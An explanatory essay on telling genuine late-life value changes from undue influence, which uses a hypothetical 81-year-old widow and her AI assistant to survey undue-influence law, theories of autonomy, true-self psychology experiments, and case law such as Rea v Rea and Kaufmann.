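# Mistaking genuine late-life changes of values for manipulation

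## Undue influence and the two ways of misjudging a changed mind

Undue influence is pressure or manipulation that replaces a person's own choice with someone else's. A court that finds it can set aside a will, a gift or a contract. Many of the disputes concern older people, and they are hard to judge because older people also change their minds on their own. They convert, fall in love, quarrel with their children and rewrite their wills, and to an outsider these changes can look just like the result of manipulation. An AI assistant that handles a person's money, letters and appointments can face the same difficulty before any lawyer does.

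Ruth, a hypothetical widow, is 81. Within fourteen months she joins a small church, takes a new partner and stops speaking to her son. She then asks her AI assistant to send the church $40,000 and arrange a new will.

In one history that fits these facts, Ruth grew up in a church and gave it up when she married a man who couldn't stand religion. After his death she went back, and at a church lunch she met a retired bus driver whose company she liked. Her son told her over the phone that the congregation was a cult and asked for her bank passwords. After the third such call, she stopped answering. She has been thinking about the $40,000 since the winter, when the roof of the church hall began to leak.

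In another version of the case, the partner sought her out. He already belonged to the church, and within a few months he was driving her everywhere and answering her phone. He and the pastor bring up the gift most evenings, and she has said no several times. This week he told her that the chance to buy a new hall ends on Friday, and that he could not stay with a woman who let her friends down. She asks for the transfer so that the evenings will be quiet again. Real cases are similar. *The Testamentary Doctrine of Undue Influence* (Spivack, 2010) describes one in which an older woman gave power of attorney to a man she had met a few months earlier, who had become almost her only company.

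Ruth's bank statements, her calendar and the wording of her request could be much the same in either history. In the first, she has had a genuine change, meaning a change of values, loyalties or plans that is her own. It would still be her own if it were sudden or unwise, or if friends at church had prompted it.

### What makes influence undue

In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the California Court of Appeal gave the usual American formula for undue influence, describing it as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". The case concerned a schoolteacher who, just out of police custody and forty hours without sleep, signed a resignation that two superiors had brought to his apartment. Tiffany's *The Law Of Real Property and Other Interests In Land* also gives nearly the same words as the test for wills. The wording is English in origin, as the California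 judges were paraphrasing what Sir James Wilde told a jury in *Hall v Hall* in 1868.

Both halves of the formula matter. If Ruth's partner argues for the gift all evening and she comes to agree, he has convinced her judgment and the gift is her own choice, even if she found the arguing tiresome. If she still thinks the gift is a mistake but sends it to make him stop, her will has given way without her judgment being convinced. Sir James Hannen, another Victorian judge, expressed the victim's position as "this is not my wish, but I must do it".

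The law allows a lot of persuasion. Wilde told his jury that a testator (a person who makes a will) "may be led but not driven". He said people may press a testator with appeals to affection, family ties, gratitude or pity, but may not work on fears or hopes until the testator gives in for the sake of peace and quiet.

Fraud differs because it requires deception. Under the California rules that the court applied in *Odorizzi*, someone must knowingly misstate or hide an important fact, and the victim must act on the deception. If the partner tells Ruth that her son is planning to put her in a home, and knows that he isn't, that is the kind of lie fraud requires. The nightly pressure would count as undue influence even if everything the partner said were true.

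Duress requires harsher pressure than undue influence does. The California code, as reprinted in the California Law Revision Commission's *Donative Transfer Restrictions* (2008), defines duress as unlawfully confining a person or a close relative, or unlawfully holding their property. The code calls threats of such confinement, of violence or of injury to someone's character "menace". The teacher's superiors had threatened only to begin dismissal proceedings, which they were entitled to do, so the judges rejected his claim of duress but let his claim of undue influence go ahead.

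Lack of mental capacity concerns the testator alone. Roughly, a person has capacity to make a will if she understands what a will does, what she owns and who might expect to inherit. Someone can pass that test easily and still give in to pressure. In *Undue Influence*, a newspaper reporter who covered *Hall v Hall* noted that the testator was "undoubtedly sane", but the jury rejected his will because of his wife's influence over him. The testator's condition still matters to undue influence, which the California Court of Appeal treated as a mismatch between one person's weakness and another's pressure. The frailer the person, the less pressure it takes. The weakness can be slight or temporary, and the judges counted emotional anguish and a "lack of full vigor due to age".

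The formula fits a victim who knows she is giving in better than one whom somebody has cut off from her friends and worked on for a year, until she sincerely agrees. American courts have broadened the doctrine to reach more cases of the second kind. Scalise (2008), in *Undue Influence and the Law of Wills*, describes how nineteenth-century judges demanded proof of coercion or fraud, while by the 1940s a leading handbook used the wording of substituting another's volition for the testator's. The broader wording covers more manipulation but makes it harder to distinguish from ordinary persuasion, since a good argument also leaves a person wanting what somebody else wanted first.

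### Who has to prove it

In England and Wales, the person who challenges a will must prove undue influence. Lord Justice Newey set out the rules in the Court of Appeal's *Rita Rea v Remo Rea & Ors* (2024), a dispute between a daughter and her three brothers over their mother's house. The challenger must show that, more likely than not, someone coerced the testator and the will resulted from that coercion. Showing that the person had the opportunity or power to coerce the testator is not enough. Circumstantial evidence can be sufficient, since coercion happens in private. But if an innocent explanation is just as likely, the will stands.

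Ruth's $40,000 would come under a different rule because it is a lifetime gift. For such gifts, English courts can presume undue influence from the relationship between giver and receiver, which means they treat manipulation as proved unless the other side disproves it. They refused to adopt this presumption for wills. Scalise cites *Parfitt v Lawless* (1872), in which a priest lived in the testator's house, heard her confessions and received most of her estate, and the court would not presume undue influence from his position. An English judge could therefore presume undue influence in Ruth's gift to the church but not in a legacy to the same church.

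The English rule for wills may not last. In May 2025 the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, said in *Recommendations to modernise wills law to promote testamentary freedom* that undue influence was too difficult to prove, and proposed that courts should be able to infer it from reasonable grounds for suspicion. The evidential burden would then pass to whoever is defending the will, according to Legal Futures' *Electronic wills at heart of overhaul of 188-year-old law*. The government owed a full response by May 2026 but had not published one by 25 November, when Rose (2026), in *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills*, reported the minister's promise to do so "as soon as possible".

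Most American states already have a presumption of undue influence for wills. The ACTEC Foundation's *The New Undue Influence*, by the law professors David Horton and Reid Weisbord, lists its two usual elements: a confidential relationship between the testator and the alleged wrongdoer, and suspicious circumstances around the transfer. A relationship is confidential when one person justifiably relies on the other's honesty and loyalty, as a client relies on a lawyer. As early as 1914, the Michigan Supreme Court put a sick person's will in favour of a priest or spiritual adviser in the same class. Circumstances are suspicious if, for instance, the beneficiary helped to prepare the will or it was drawn up secretly or hastily.

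States have different rules for presuming undue influence. According to the California Law Revision Commission, the state's judge-made rule requires a confidential relationship, the beneficiary's participation in making the document, and an "undue profit". Some Tennessee courts presume undue influence from a confidential relationship and a benefit to the dominant party, and then require clear and convincing evidence that the transaction was fair. Scalise notes that some courts, including some in Indiana and West Virginia, refuse to presume undue influence at all. Several legislatures have added presumptions against particular kinds of beneficiary, such as paid carers.

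Suppose Ruth makes a new will in her partner's favour and dies the next year, and nobody else knows what happened between them in private. Under the English rule, the will stands. In a state with a presumption of undue influence, a partner who handled her affairs and took her to the lawyer may have to prove that she acted freely. If he can't, he loses, even if he was honest.

### The markers

A marker is an outward fact that people treat as a sign of manipulation. *Susceptibility to Undue Influence* (Herrmann, Whaley and colleagues, 2021) has the fullest list, with dozens of markers that two geriatric psychiatrists and two estate lawyers gathered from the medical and legal literature. The table gives a selection and indicates which ones Ruth shows on the bare facts.

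| What the marker concerns | Examples from Herrmann and colleagues | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| The testator | Over 75; female; widowed or divorced; living alone; recently bereaved; estranged from children; family conflict; cognitive impairment | Over 75, female, widowed, estranged from her son, in a family conflict |
| The suspected influencer | A "suitor"; a caregiver; a more distant relative; someone who lives with the testator; someone short of money | A suitor |
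| Their relationship | Dependence for daily care; isolation from friends and relatives; threats to withdraw care or love | Unknown |
| The making of the will | Radical change in the influencer's favour; influencer arranges or attends the lawyer's appointment; lawyer unknown to the testator; gifts or powers of attorney alongside the will | A large gift alongside the will |

Seven markers are present in both histories before anyone has asked Ruth a question. There will be more if the new will favours her partner over her son, and the assistant will add one itself if it books a lawyer she has never met. Only the row about the relationship would distinguish the two histories, and an outsider can't fill it in.

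Many American courts use a four-part test that has the same weakness. They ask whether the testator was susceptible, whether the influencer had the opportunity to influence her, whether he was disposed to do so, and whether he got the result. Any partner of a bereaved woman of 81 has the opportunity, and if she names him in her will, he has the result too. Only disposition separates an honest partner from a dishonest one, and it is the hardest of the four to observe.

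The list in *Odorizzi* is more useful here because it describes how people apply pressure rather than who the victim is. The judges named seven signs: an odd time for the discussion, an odd place for the signing, a demand to finish at once, dire warnings about delay, several persuaders against one person, no adviser on that person's side, and claims that there is no time to consult one. Ruth's second history has at least three of these (the Friday deadline, the warnings, the partner and pastor together), and her first has none. This comparison doesn't show how well any marker works in practice, and Herrmann and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether the markers on their own list are valid or reliable.

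### Two errors and a base rate

Anyone who judges Ruth's request can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a genuine change judged to be manipulation, for example if Ruth wanted the roof mended and someone stopped her. A false negative, or missed manipulation, occurs if the partner pressured her into the request and the money was paid out. Without better evidence, a stricter rule reduces missed manipulation but produces more false positives, and a laxer rule does the opposite.

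How many of each to expect depends on the base rate, which is how common manipulation is in the group being judged before anyone looks at a marker. Lord Hoffmann illustrated the point by saying that it takes more cogent evidence to show that a creature seen in Regent's Park was a lioness than that it was an Alsatian. Lady Hale later pointed out that if the animal is seen beside the zoo's lion enclosure when the door is open, it may well be more likely to be a lion. In the same way, manipulation should be more common among people whose bank has reported concerns about them to the authorities than among everyone of Ruth's age who changes a will. Lord Justice Newey thought that judges will often be right to start from the view that undue influence is improbable, since would-be heirs are more likely to rely on affection or gratitude than on coercion. He offered no figures to support this claim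 about the base rate.

### The assistant's position

Courts judge a will after the person who made it has died. Anna Rea, the mother in the English case, signed hers in December 2015 and died the following July. The first trial upheld the will in 2019, a retrial struck it down in 2023, and the Court of Appeal did not settle the matter until February 2024. None of the brothers' witnesses could say anything about how she came to make it.

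An assistant gets Ruth's request while she is alive, and may have only minutes before she expects the money to move. It could override her, which means refusing or reversing what she now asks for because it isn't really her wish. Unlike a probate judge, it can also ask her about the request. A question, a private conversation, a short delay and an independent adviser are all graded responses that stop short of override. The California Court of Appeal thought a complaint of excessive pressure would have been extremely unlikely if the superintendent had seen the teacher in his office during business hours, told him that he was free to consult a lawyer and let him decide overnight. A night's wait and a talk with someone independent would remove the Friday deadline in Ruth's second history and barely inconvenience her in the first.

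Asking people whether they are under pressure doesn't always settle the question. Anna Rea told her doctor she was under none when he asked her directly, and her solicitor saw her without her daughter on the day she signed, yet two trials reached opposite results. An assistant is in a worse position than the doctor in one respect, because it may not know who else is in the room or whether Ruth is the one typing. An assistant that holds back a payment also shifts the burden of proof to Ruth, who has to explain what she is doing with her own money. In an American probate court, the beneficiary has to rebut the presumption of undue influence, after the testator's death.

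## When a late change of values is the person's own

Even if the assistant knew everything about how Ruth came to make her request, it would still need a way to decide whether the wish was hers. Philosophers have argued over this since the early 1970s, usually as a question about autonomy, or self-government. Some look at what the person endorses today, some at how she came to want it, and others at how well it fits the life she has led, but each approach gives the wrong answer in some version of Ruth's case.

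### What she endorses now

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that what matters is a person's attitude to her own desires. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, such as send the money, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a first-order desire. Someone has a second-order volition if she wants a particular desire to be her will, meaning the desire that moves her to act. An addict who loathes his craving but takes the drug acts on a desire that he doesn't want to act on. Frankfurt called a person who doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act a "wanton".

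People can stand back from their desires and want to act on some but not others. On this argument, Ruth's will is her own when she acts on a desire that she wants to act on. If she wishes the desire had no hold on her, she is in the addict's position. It makes no difference how she came to have the desire or to approve of it.

In the first history, Ruth wants to pay for the roof and is glad to be someone who wants to. In the second, a longing for quiet evenings makes her ask for the transfer, and she wishes she were strong enough to ignore that longing. So only the first gift is her own, and the legal formula gives the same result.

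The test fails if the partner keeps manipulating Ruth. Suppose he spends another year steering her away from friends who would argue with him, until she believes in the gift and is proud of it. She now endorses her desire as firmly as the Ruth who wanted the roof mended, so she passes. The test is therefore less likely to detect manipulation when the manipulator is skilful.

Frankfurt accepted this result. He thought that if people identify with what moves them, it does not matter how they came to do so, because everybody's values have outside causes. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, agrees that no person is self-made. If an outside cause were enough to disqualify a value, Ruth's love for her son would be disqualified too. But this shows only that some outside causes are harmless, and the partner's year of work may not be one of them.

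Frankfurt also had to explain why approving of a desire makes it a person's own, since the partner may have caused the approval too. He replied that a person who commits herself decisively to a desire needs no further level of approval. Christman considers one reading of "decisively", that objectively good reasons support the desire whether or not she knows them. He rejects it because whether a desire is her own would then have little to do with what real people decide and judge for themselves.

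People whose values have genuinely changed can also fail the endorsement test, because someone in the middle of a change may disapprove of it for a while. Ruth, for example, might give gladly but still imagine her late husband calling her a fool, and wish she were less soft-hearted.

### How she came to want it

Weimer (2014), in *Autonomy and History*, describes it as a common view that a desire is autonomous only if it has the right sort of history, which usually means proper origins. Christman's version has three conditions, and Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes them in full. In plainer words, they are:

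1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended.
2. Her lack of resistance did not come about under influences that inhibit self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

For Christman, minimal rationality requires only that her beliefs don't plainly contradict one another and that her preferences are transitive. If she prefers the roof to a cruise and the cruise to a new car, she must also prefer the roof to the car. The conditions also don't limit what she can want. An unwise gift can meet them, and so can a decision to live under the pastor's direction, much as a nun lives under the rule of her order.

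Mele noticed that the third condition covers only reflection on how the desire developed. Christman told him in a letter that he also wanted to require that the person be minimally rational now. This matters in old age because Ruth could form a wish carefully at 75 and be unable to reconsider it at 81.

Christman's conditions easily distinguish Ruth's two histories. In the first, if someone took her through all the events from her widowhood to the leaking roof, she would find nothing to resist. In the second, she did resist, by saying no several times. If her partner had won her over after another year, she would no longer be resisting, but she would fail Christman's second condition if isolation and tiredness had kept her from thinking the matter through. The exhausted schoolteacher in *Odorizzi* would fail it too.

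Real converts are harder to judge, because some fight their new beliefs for years. C. S. Lewis described himself as a dejected and reluctant convert who finally gave in. On a strict reading he fails the first condition, though few people think he was manipulated into Christianity. Grief is another difficulty, because it clouds reflection but is also part of why Ruth went back to church.

The first condition also doesn't specify whether Ruth should review the history by her present values or her past ones. If she uses her present values, she can end up approving of manipulation, because the process under review gave her those values. After a year with her partner, she may well be grateful for his patience. If she uses the values she held during her marriage, she can end up condemning an honest conversion, since she might have resisted the church in both histories.

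Mele's own requirement is weaker. In his best-known example, a dean wishes that Beth worked as hard as her colleague Ann, and has brainwashers secretly give Ann's values to Beth. The two women now want the same things and endorse them equally. If Ann's values are her own and Beth's are not, the difference must lie in how they got them. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* (2020), a commentary on one of Mele's later books, describes his condition as negative, meaning that the person's present state must not have come about in certain ways. Ruth's faith therefore meets the condition as long as she did not acquire it in a way that bypassed her ability to weigh it and turn it down, and nobody has to show that she found it in a good way.

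Followers of Frankfurt can reply that Beth's new values are now as much her own as Ann's are. The commentary suggests that a manipulated reversal of values may reduce a person's blameworthiness without removing it. Perhaps a wish can also be partly someone's own, but that would be hard for an assistant to act on, because it must either send the $40,000 or not.

Ruth's partner is a harder case than the brainwashers because he influences her through her own reasoning. He gives her arguments, leaves out facts and keeps other people's arguments away from her. One could call this partial bypassing, but would then have to say how much bypassing is too much.

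All these historical tests need facts that outsiders rarely have. Ruth's bank statements don't show what her partner says in the evenings. When the history is unknown, the result depends on what the judge assumes at the start. Courts will then tend to miss manipulation under the English rule for wills, and to strike down some honest wills under the American presumption of undue influence.

### How well it fits her earlier life

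When relatives say that their mother would never have done such a thing, they judge the change by how well it fits her past. Some philosophers have defended more careful versions of this idea. Christman quotes Marilyn Friedman's proposal that a person becomes autonomous by integrating her desires, her everyday standards and her highest principles, with none taking priority over the others. A stricter version would require each desire to fit her whole character or a coherent plan for her whole life.

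Ruth's result then depends on how far back one looks. Her return to church fits her childhood but not her marriage. If she had been a lifelong atheist who went into a church after the funeral and found that she believed, her new faith would fit neither. Such a convert has by definition broken with her earlier values, so a strict test of fit would wrongly flag every such conversion as manipulation.

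The test misses manipulation too. If Ruth had given to churches all her life, a gift to one more would look in character, and a swindler who knew this would ask for that. Christman makes the more fundamental objection that manipulators could give a person a coherent set of desires, or condition her so severely that she developed her whole life along the lines they wanted.

Christman later gave the past a less demanding role. *Assessing "non-alienation" in John Christman's conception of personal autonomy* (Quante, 2012) describes how Christman began from Frankfurt's and Gerald Dworkin's theories of higher-order desires and added a historical component. In the 2009 version of his theory, a trait is not the person's own if, on undistorted reflection, she would feel and judge that she could not sustain it as part of an acceptable story of her life. "I didn't believe for fifty years, and then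 I did" can be such a story. But Ruth has to find the story acceptable today, so the test has the same weakness as present endorsement, and her partner may have helped shape the story.

Fit with a person's earlier values is more useful as evidence that a change is her own than as a definition of what makes it her own. A sharp break with the past is a fair reason to ask Ruth what happened, though no one can infer the answer from the break alone.

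### Why a convert may be unable to justify herself

A genuine convert may be unable to give reasons for her new values that her former self would accept. The philosopher L. A. Paul explained why in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as tasting durian for the first time, teach people something they could not have learned any other way. Some also change what people care about most. Having a child or undergoing a religious conversion can do both.

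On the usual account of rational choice, a person estimates how much she would value each possible outcome, weights each value by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. A woman who has never believed in God can't know what belief would be like for her, so she has no value to put in. Her values may also change along the way. Write V₁ for what she values before the conversion and V₂ for what she values after it. Then both of these can be true:

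V₁(keep the money) > V₁(give it to the church)

V₂(give it to the church) > V₂(keep the money)

The usual account starts from one set of values and has no rule for choosing between two sets. If an assistant asks the former atheist to justify her gift by her earlier values (V₁), she can't do so, no matter how genuine her change is.

Paul's most famous illustration is an offer to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted loves the new life and says that humans can't understand it, but members of a coercive sect may say the same about outsiders. Ruth may be unable to justify the gift in her old terms, and may say that others would have to have been there to understand, but neither is good evidence of whether somebody manipulated her.

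Critics of Paul reply that people can learn from others who have already made the same change, for example by asking other widows how joining a church turned out. Paul answers that such reports describe how other people fared, and that a person who defers to them gives up deciding from her own point of view. Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), objects that people seldom change their values all at once. They work towards values they only partly grasp, like a student who takes a music class for the credit and slowly learns to appreciate the music.

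If Callard is right, it is fairer to ask Ruth how she changed than whether her old self would approve. She can describe who invited her to the first lunch, when she began to pray again, what she doubted and whom she talked to about it. If she had been under pressure, she could also describe steps like these, but her partner might be involved in all of them.

### How observers judge whose change it is

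Philosophers test their theories against intuitions about cases, and relatives and professionals often have little but intuition to go on. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied the source of these intuitions by asking when people think a change reveals someone's "true self", or who they really are deep down. In their first study, 130 people read short descriptions of someone whose behaviour had changed for the better, for the worse or in some neutral way. They attributed more of the good changes than the bad ones to the true self. The second study, with 201 people, showed that observers' own moral values affected what they saw as another person's true self.

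The third study was about a man named Mark, whose feelings and beliefs conflict. Some participants read that Mark thinks homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. Others read that he thinks it is perfectly acceptable but has negative feelings about same-sex couples. In *Good Selves, True Selves*, Faraci and Shoemaker give the approximate percentages for the two most relevant answers.

| What belongs to Mark's true self | Liberals | Conservatives |
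|---|---|---|
| Attracted to men, thinks it wrong: only his feelings | 57% | 26% |
| Attracted to men, thinks it wrong: both feelings and beliefs | 30% | 42% |
| Negative feelings, thinks it acceptable: only his feelings | 38% | 68% |
| Negative feelings, thinks it acceptable: both feelings and beliefs | 43% | 20% |

Everyone in a given condition read the same facts about Mark, but liberals were about twice as likely as conservatives to treat his attraction to men as the whole of the real Mark. Conservatives were nearly twice as likely as liberals to treat his negative feelings that way.

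In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans, following a preregistered plan. Each participant judged four good changes, four bad ones and four neutral ones. On average, participants attributed 2.72 of the good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of the bad and 1.46 of the neutral. Two of the eight moral items did not fit this pattern. The item about a romantic partner showed no clear difference between good and bad changes, and in the item about a boss, 59% saw the true self in a change for the worse, compared with 44% for a change for the better.

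The political result is closer to Ruth's situation, because one of the four changes classed as conservative was from atheist to religious. The table shows how strongly participants agreed, on a nine-point scale, that the person's true self had emerged.

| Direction of the change | Liberal observers (414) | Conservative observers (218) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards liberal values | 6.11 | 5.57 |
| Towards conservative values | 4.89 | 6.63 |

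The gap was wider at the extremes, where the most liberal participants gave the conservative changes 4.34 and the most conservative gave them 7.03. The interaction between observers' politics and the direction of the change accounted for about 35% of the relevant variation, compared with 4% in the original 2014 study. The share explained by whether the change was good or bad fell from 39% to 20%. Lee and Feldman left out the study about Mark, partly because attitudes to its subject were sensitive and changing fast.

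The pattern doesn't seem to depend on American optimism. In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues found it even among people with a low opinion of humanity, and to a similar degree in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia. Two contributors to an online discussion, *'True self' Journal Club*, suggested that people just like to think well of themselves. The reply was that people judge others' true selves just as favorably.

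These experiments also weaken the intuitive support for Frankfurt's view. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, compares two versions of a woman called Sandra. In one she craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and most people say that the craving isn't the real Sandra. In the other she is repelled by heroin and wishes she weren't, because her friends all take it. She rejects her own feeling in both cases, yet people tend to see the revulsion as part of her true self. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, report the same pattern in how people use the word "values". People say that a man with an unwanted pull towards racial equality values equality, but they don't say that a man with an unwanted pull towards discrimination values discrimination. Frankfurt could answer that he was explaining what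 makes a desire someone's own, whatever most people think, but he would then need an argument that didn't rely on intuitions about the addict.

Faraci and Shoemaker doubt that people always see others as good deep down. They suggest that observers give people the benefit of the doubt when an outside explanation for bad behaviour is readily available. In their experiment, 307 people each read one of four stories about a racist called Tom, who spits on a black man in two of them and helps him up in the other two. Participants blamed Tom less for spitting, and saw less of his true self in the act, if he had grown up on an isolated island where everyone taught him racism than if he had become racist after a decent upbringing.

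This explanation is worrying in Ruth's case because when an older person has a new partner, others can easily attribute her change of values to him. Someone who dislikes Ruth's gift can still think well of her by blaming her partner. That feels kind, but if her change was genuine, it mistakes her own choice for manipulation.

Participants in the experiments read only a few lines about a stranger, and some complained that they knew nothing of the person's motives. A son who knows his mother well knows more about her motives, though he may also have an inheritance at stake. The experiments had no correct answers to compare the judgments with, so they show that approval shifts the judgment, but not how often the judgment is wrong. The shift was also moderate, with liberal observers rating the conservative changes near the middle of the scale.

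Relatives' sense that someone is no longer herself seems to work in a similar way. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman review research on the families of people with brain disease in *The True Self*. Whether relatives still saw a patient as the same person depended almost entirely on whether the patient's moral capacities had survived. Families saw deeper changes in patients with frontotemporal dementia, which mainly disrupts those capacities, than in patients with Alzheimer's disease. Relatives' alarm can therefore be a good reason for a medical check, but it is weaker evidence of manipulation by a partner.

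Ruth's son, who thinks the church is a cult, will feel that he has lost his real mother, while her pastor will feel that he has finally met the real Ruth. Both may be sincere. Observers tend to mistake a genuine change for manipulation when they disapprove of it, and to miss real manipulation when they approve of the change. An AI assistant is not obviously exempt, since it learned from text written by people who judge this way. Anyone who feels sure about Ruth could test that judgment by imagining the opposite change under the same pressure. She would be leaving a church and giving $40,000 to cancer research, with the same Friday deadline and the same partner answering her phone. If that seems better, the judgment rests on approval of the cause.

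### What each mistake takes from her

Christman's *Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988) reports Joel Feinberg's view that "autonomy" has four related meanings: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, an ideal of character based on that condition, and the sovereign authority to govern oneself. The two mistakes harm autonomy in different senses.

Suppose the assistant decides that the Ruth who wants the roof mended is a victim, and refuses the payment. She still has the capacity to decide, but the assistant has taken over her authority to do so. The money is still in her account, but she can't use it for the roof. If the assistant also alerts the bank or her son, she may lose control of her cards and her choice of lawyer.

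The mistake also harms the people around her. Her partner learns that others regard him as a predator, and he may decide that the friendship isn't worth keeping. Her son appears to have been right about the cult, which makes it harder for her to reconcile with him as an equal. Giving may be part of how she worships, so a refusal interferes with her faith, and people who refuse for this reason are treating that faith as a symptom.

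People also stop treating Ruth as the authority on her own life. Normally, her explanation of why she did something counts, but once people have decided that the partner is behind it, they hear her reasons as his. They take calm as a sign that he has coached her and anger as a sign that she is unstable, so nothing she says can help her.

Delay also matters more at Ruth's age. A woman of forty who wins back control of her affairs after two years can still do most of what she had planned. Ruth, at 81, may have few years left in which she is well enough to travel with her partner or sing in the choir, and she won't get them back even if someone later apologizes. If she dies before anyone corrects the mistake, she will never carry out the change.

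Now suppose the assistant sends the money for the Ruth whose partner has worn her down. She may need that $40,000 for her own care, and she may never get it back. The partner has learned that pressure works, so he may ask next for the house or power of attorney. Her friends stop calling when she doesn't call back, until he is the only person she can ask for help. If she does believe in God, he has used her belief against her, and she may find it hard to pray afterwards without thinking of him. She can't get back the years she spends on his plans, any more than another woman can get back the years she loses when her choice is mistakenly overridden.

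Manipulation can also take away Ruth's self-government, even if her formal authority is untouched. She gives the instruction herself and nobody overrules her, but she is carrying out her partner's decision. If he goes on long enough, he may also damage her capacity to decide for herself. Philosophers who write about cults describe members who learn to stop thinking of themselves as fit to make decisions. Someone like this is unlikely to complain and may defend the person who manipulated her, whereas a woman whose assistant wrongly blocks her payment knows what has happened and can protest. This difference is the best reason to think that missing manipulation can be the worse mistake. It also means respect for autonomy doesn't always favour leaving Ruth alone.

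On the other side, many people think it worse to do harm than to fail to prevent it. An assistant that wrongly blocks Ruth does the harm itself, while one that misses a manipulator only fails to stop someone else. But the assistant makes the transfer and Ruth relies on it to act for her, so it isn't a bystander. A secretary who posted the cheque knowing how those evenings went could hardly deny some responsibility. If she didn't know, her responsibility would depend largely on whether she had asked.

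## Court judgments on conversions, new partners, estrangement and unusual bequests

Judges have decided many disputes that began with a change like Ruth's. They usually know far more than an assistant would, because they can read the lawyer's notes, question the doctor and watch the suspected manipulator give evidence. They still often disagree about the same facts.

### Estrangement and unequal shares

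In 1986, soon after her divorce, Anna Rea made a will that divided everything equally among her four children. After she had a heart attack in 2009, her daughter Rita moved in and became her main carer. Two of her three sons, David and Nino, helped for part of 2015 but had stopped by mid-November. On 17 November Anna, who was 85 and used a wheelchair, told a solicitor that she wanted Rita to have the house because her sons had abandoned her.

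That remark worried the solicitor, who asked Anna's doctor to assess her. He found that she had capacity. She told him several times that this was her wish, that Rita had looked after her and that her sons had homes and jobs. In December Anna came back to sign the will, without Rita in the room. The draft gave Rita whatever remained after the house and some small gifts, but Anna changed it so that all four children would share the remainder equally. Her sons learned of the will only after her death.

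In 2023 the trial judge gave eight reasons for finding that Rita had coerced her mother. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Newey answered them one by one.

| The trial judge's reason | Lord Justice Newey's answer |
|---|---|
| Anna was frail and Rita was forceful | Anna could think for herself, and forceful people don't routinely coerce others |
| Anna depended on Rita | Six years of care could make her want to reward Rita |
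| Rita gave an untrue account of how the will came about | She may have been hiding that she had encouraged her mother, which is lawful |
| Anna replaced a will of almost thirty years' standing days after her sons stopped helping | An old will needs reviewing, and feeling abandoned was a reason to change it |
| Rita booked the solicitor and sat in on the first meeting | Older people often ask their children to make appointments, and Rita was absent when Anna revised and signed the will |
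| The will largely disinherited the sons, in words that sounded like Rita's | The solicitor drafted the words, and nobody had asked Rita about them at the trial |
| Anna may not have known that Rita owned a flat, and Rita wanted a secure home | The mistake would make a voluntary gift more likely, and Rita's motive fitted persuasion as well as coercion |
| Neither of them told the sons | They may have been embarrassed or afraid of a row |

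The trial judge thought that these facts, taken together, pointed to coercion. But a fact supports coercion only if it is more likely to occur with coercion than without it. A mother usually depends on the daughter who has cared for her for six years, and that daughter usually books the appointments, whether or not she is a bully. Adding more facts of this kind doesn't make the case much stronger. Newey thought coercion was clearly no more likely than the alternative that Rita had encouraged her mother without forcing her. He also relied on three witnesses whom the trial judge had accepted as truthful: the solicitor, the doctor and a friend of Rita's who lived in the house and described Anna as "not a push-over".

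The reversal looks right on this evidence, because Anna gave the same reasons to two professionals and revised the will while Rita was out of the room. Anna's wish may still have rested partly on a mistake. She told the doctor her daughter had nothing, but Rita owned a flat and had about £186,000 left after selling it the next spring. Anna might have chosen differently if someone had told her, but that doesn't mean anyone forced her.

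Rita began the litigation in July 2017, and it took two trials and three appeals. The Court of Appeal ordered the retrial in 2022 because the first judge had wrongly restricted the cross-examination of Rita. One of the appeal judges urged the family to settle, and another called the outcome a tragedy for all of them. If the will was Anna's own choice, the courts took more than seven years after her death to confirm it.

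An Iowa court reached the opposite result in *In re Estate of Dankbar* (1988), finding undue influence where a woman had left everything to a companion and her attorney, and nothing to her father. In *The Myth of Testamentary Freedom*, Leslie reports evidence that the woman believed her father, an alcoholic who had physically abused her, had ruined her life. In *Can Religious Influence Ever Be "Undue" Influence?*, Sherman (2008) cites the same judgment to show that a large bequest to a casual acquaintance is suspicious if the testator's father is still alive. That suspicion is sensible when nobody knows why a daughter passed over her father, but it is much less persuasive here because the woman believed he had beaten her.

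### New partners

The best-known American judgment against a partner concerns Robert Kaufmann, a wealthy New Yorker who died in middle age. According to *In re the Probate of the Will of Kaufmann*, he and Walter Weiss opened a financial consulting office in 1948. Weiss moved into Kaufmann's apartment the next year and stayed until Kaufmann died in 1959. Kaufmann left Weiss most of his estate. In a letter explaining the choice to his family, he wrote that Weiss had given him peace of mind, a healthy sex life and the courage to take up painting, and that he felt "reborn".

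Kaufmann's relatives contested the will, and two juries found undue influence. A divided appeal court threw out the first verdict because of a trial error. The New York Appellate Division (1964) upheld the second, in an opinion by Justice McNally, who had dissented the first time. Spivack (2010) recounts in *Why the Testamentary Doctrine of Undue Influence Should Be Abolished* that the judges called the letter "cogent evidence" that Weiss completely dominated Kaufmann.

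On that reasoning, nothing Kaufmann wrote could have helped. A man in love and a man under someone else's control might both write such a letter. If they are equally likely to, the letter is not evidence either way, and a court can reasonably give it no weight. The judges could count it as proof of domination only by assuming that dominated men write such letters more often than contented ones do, which is far from obvious. Spivack finds the same reasoning in English judgments of 1757 and 1807, where judges treated a giver's repeated confirmation of a gift as further evidence of influence.

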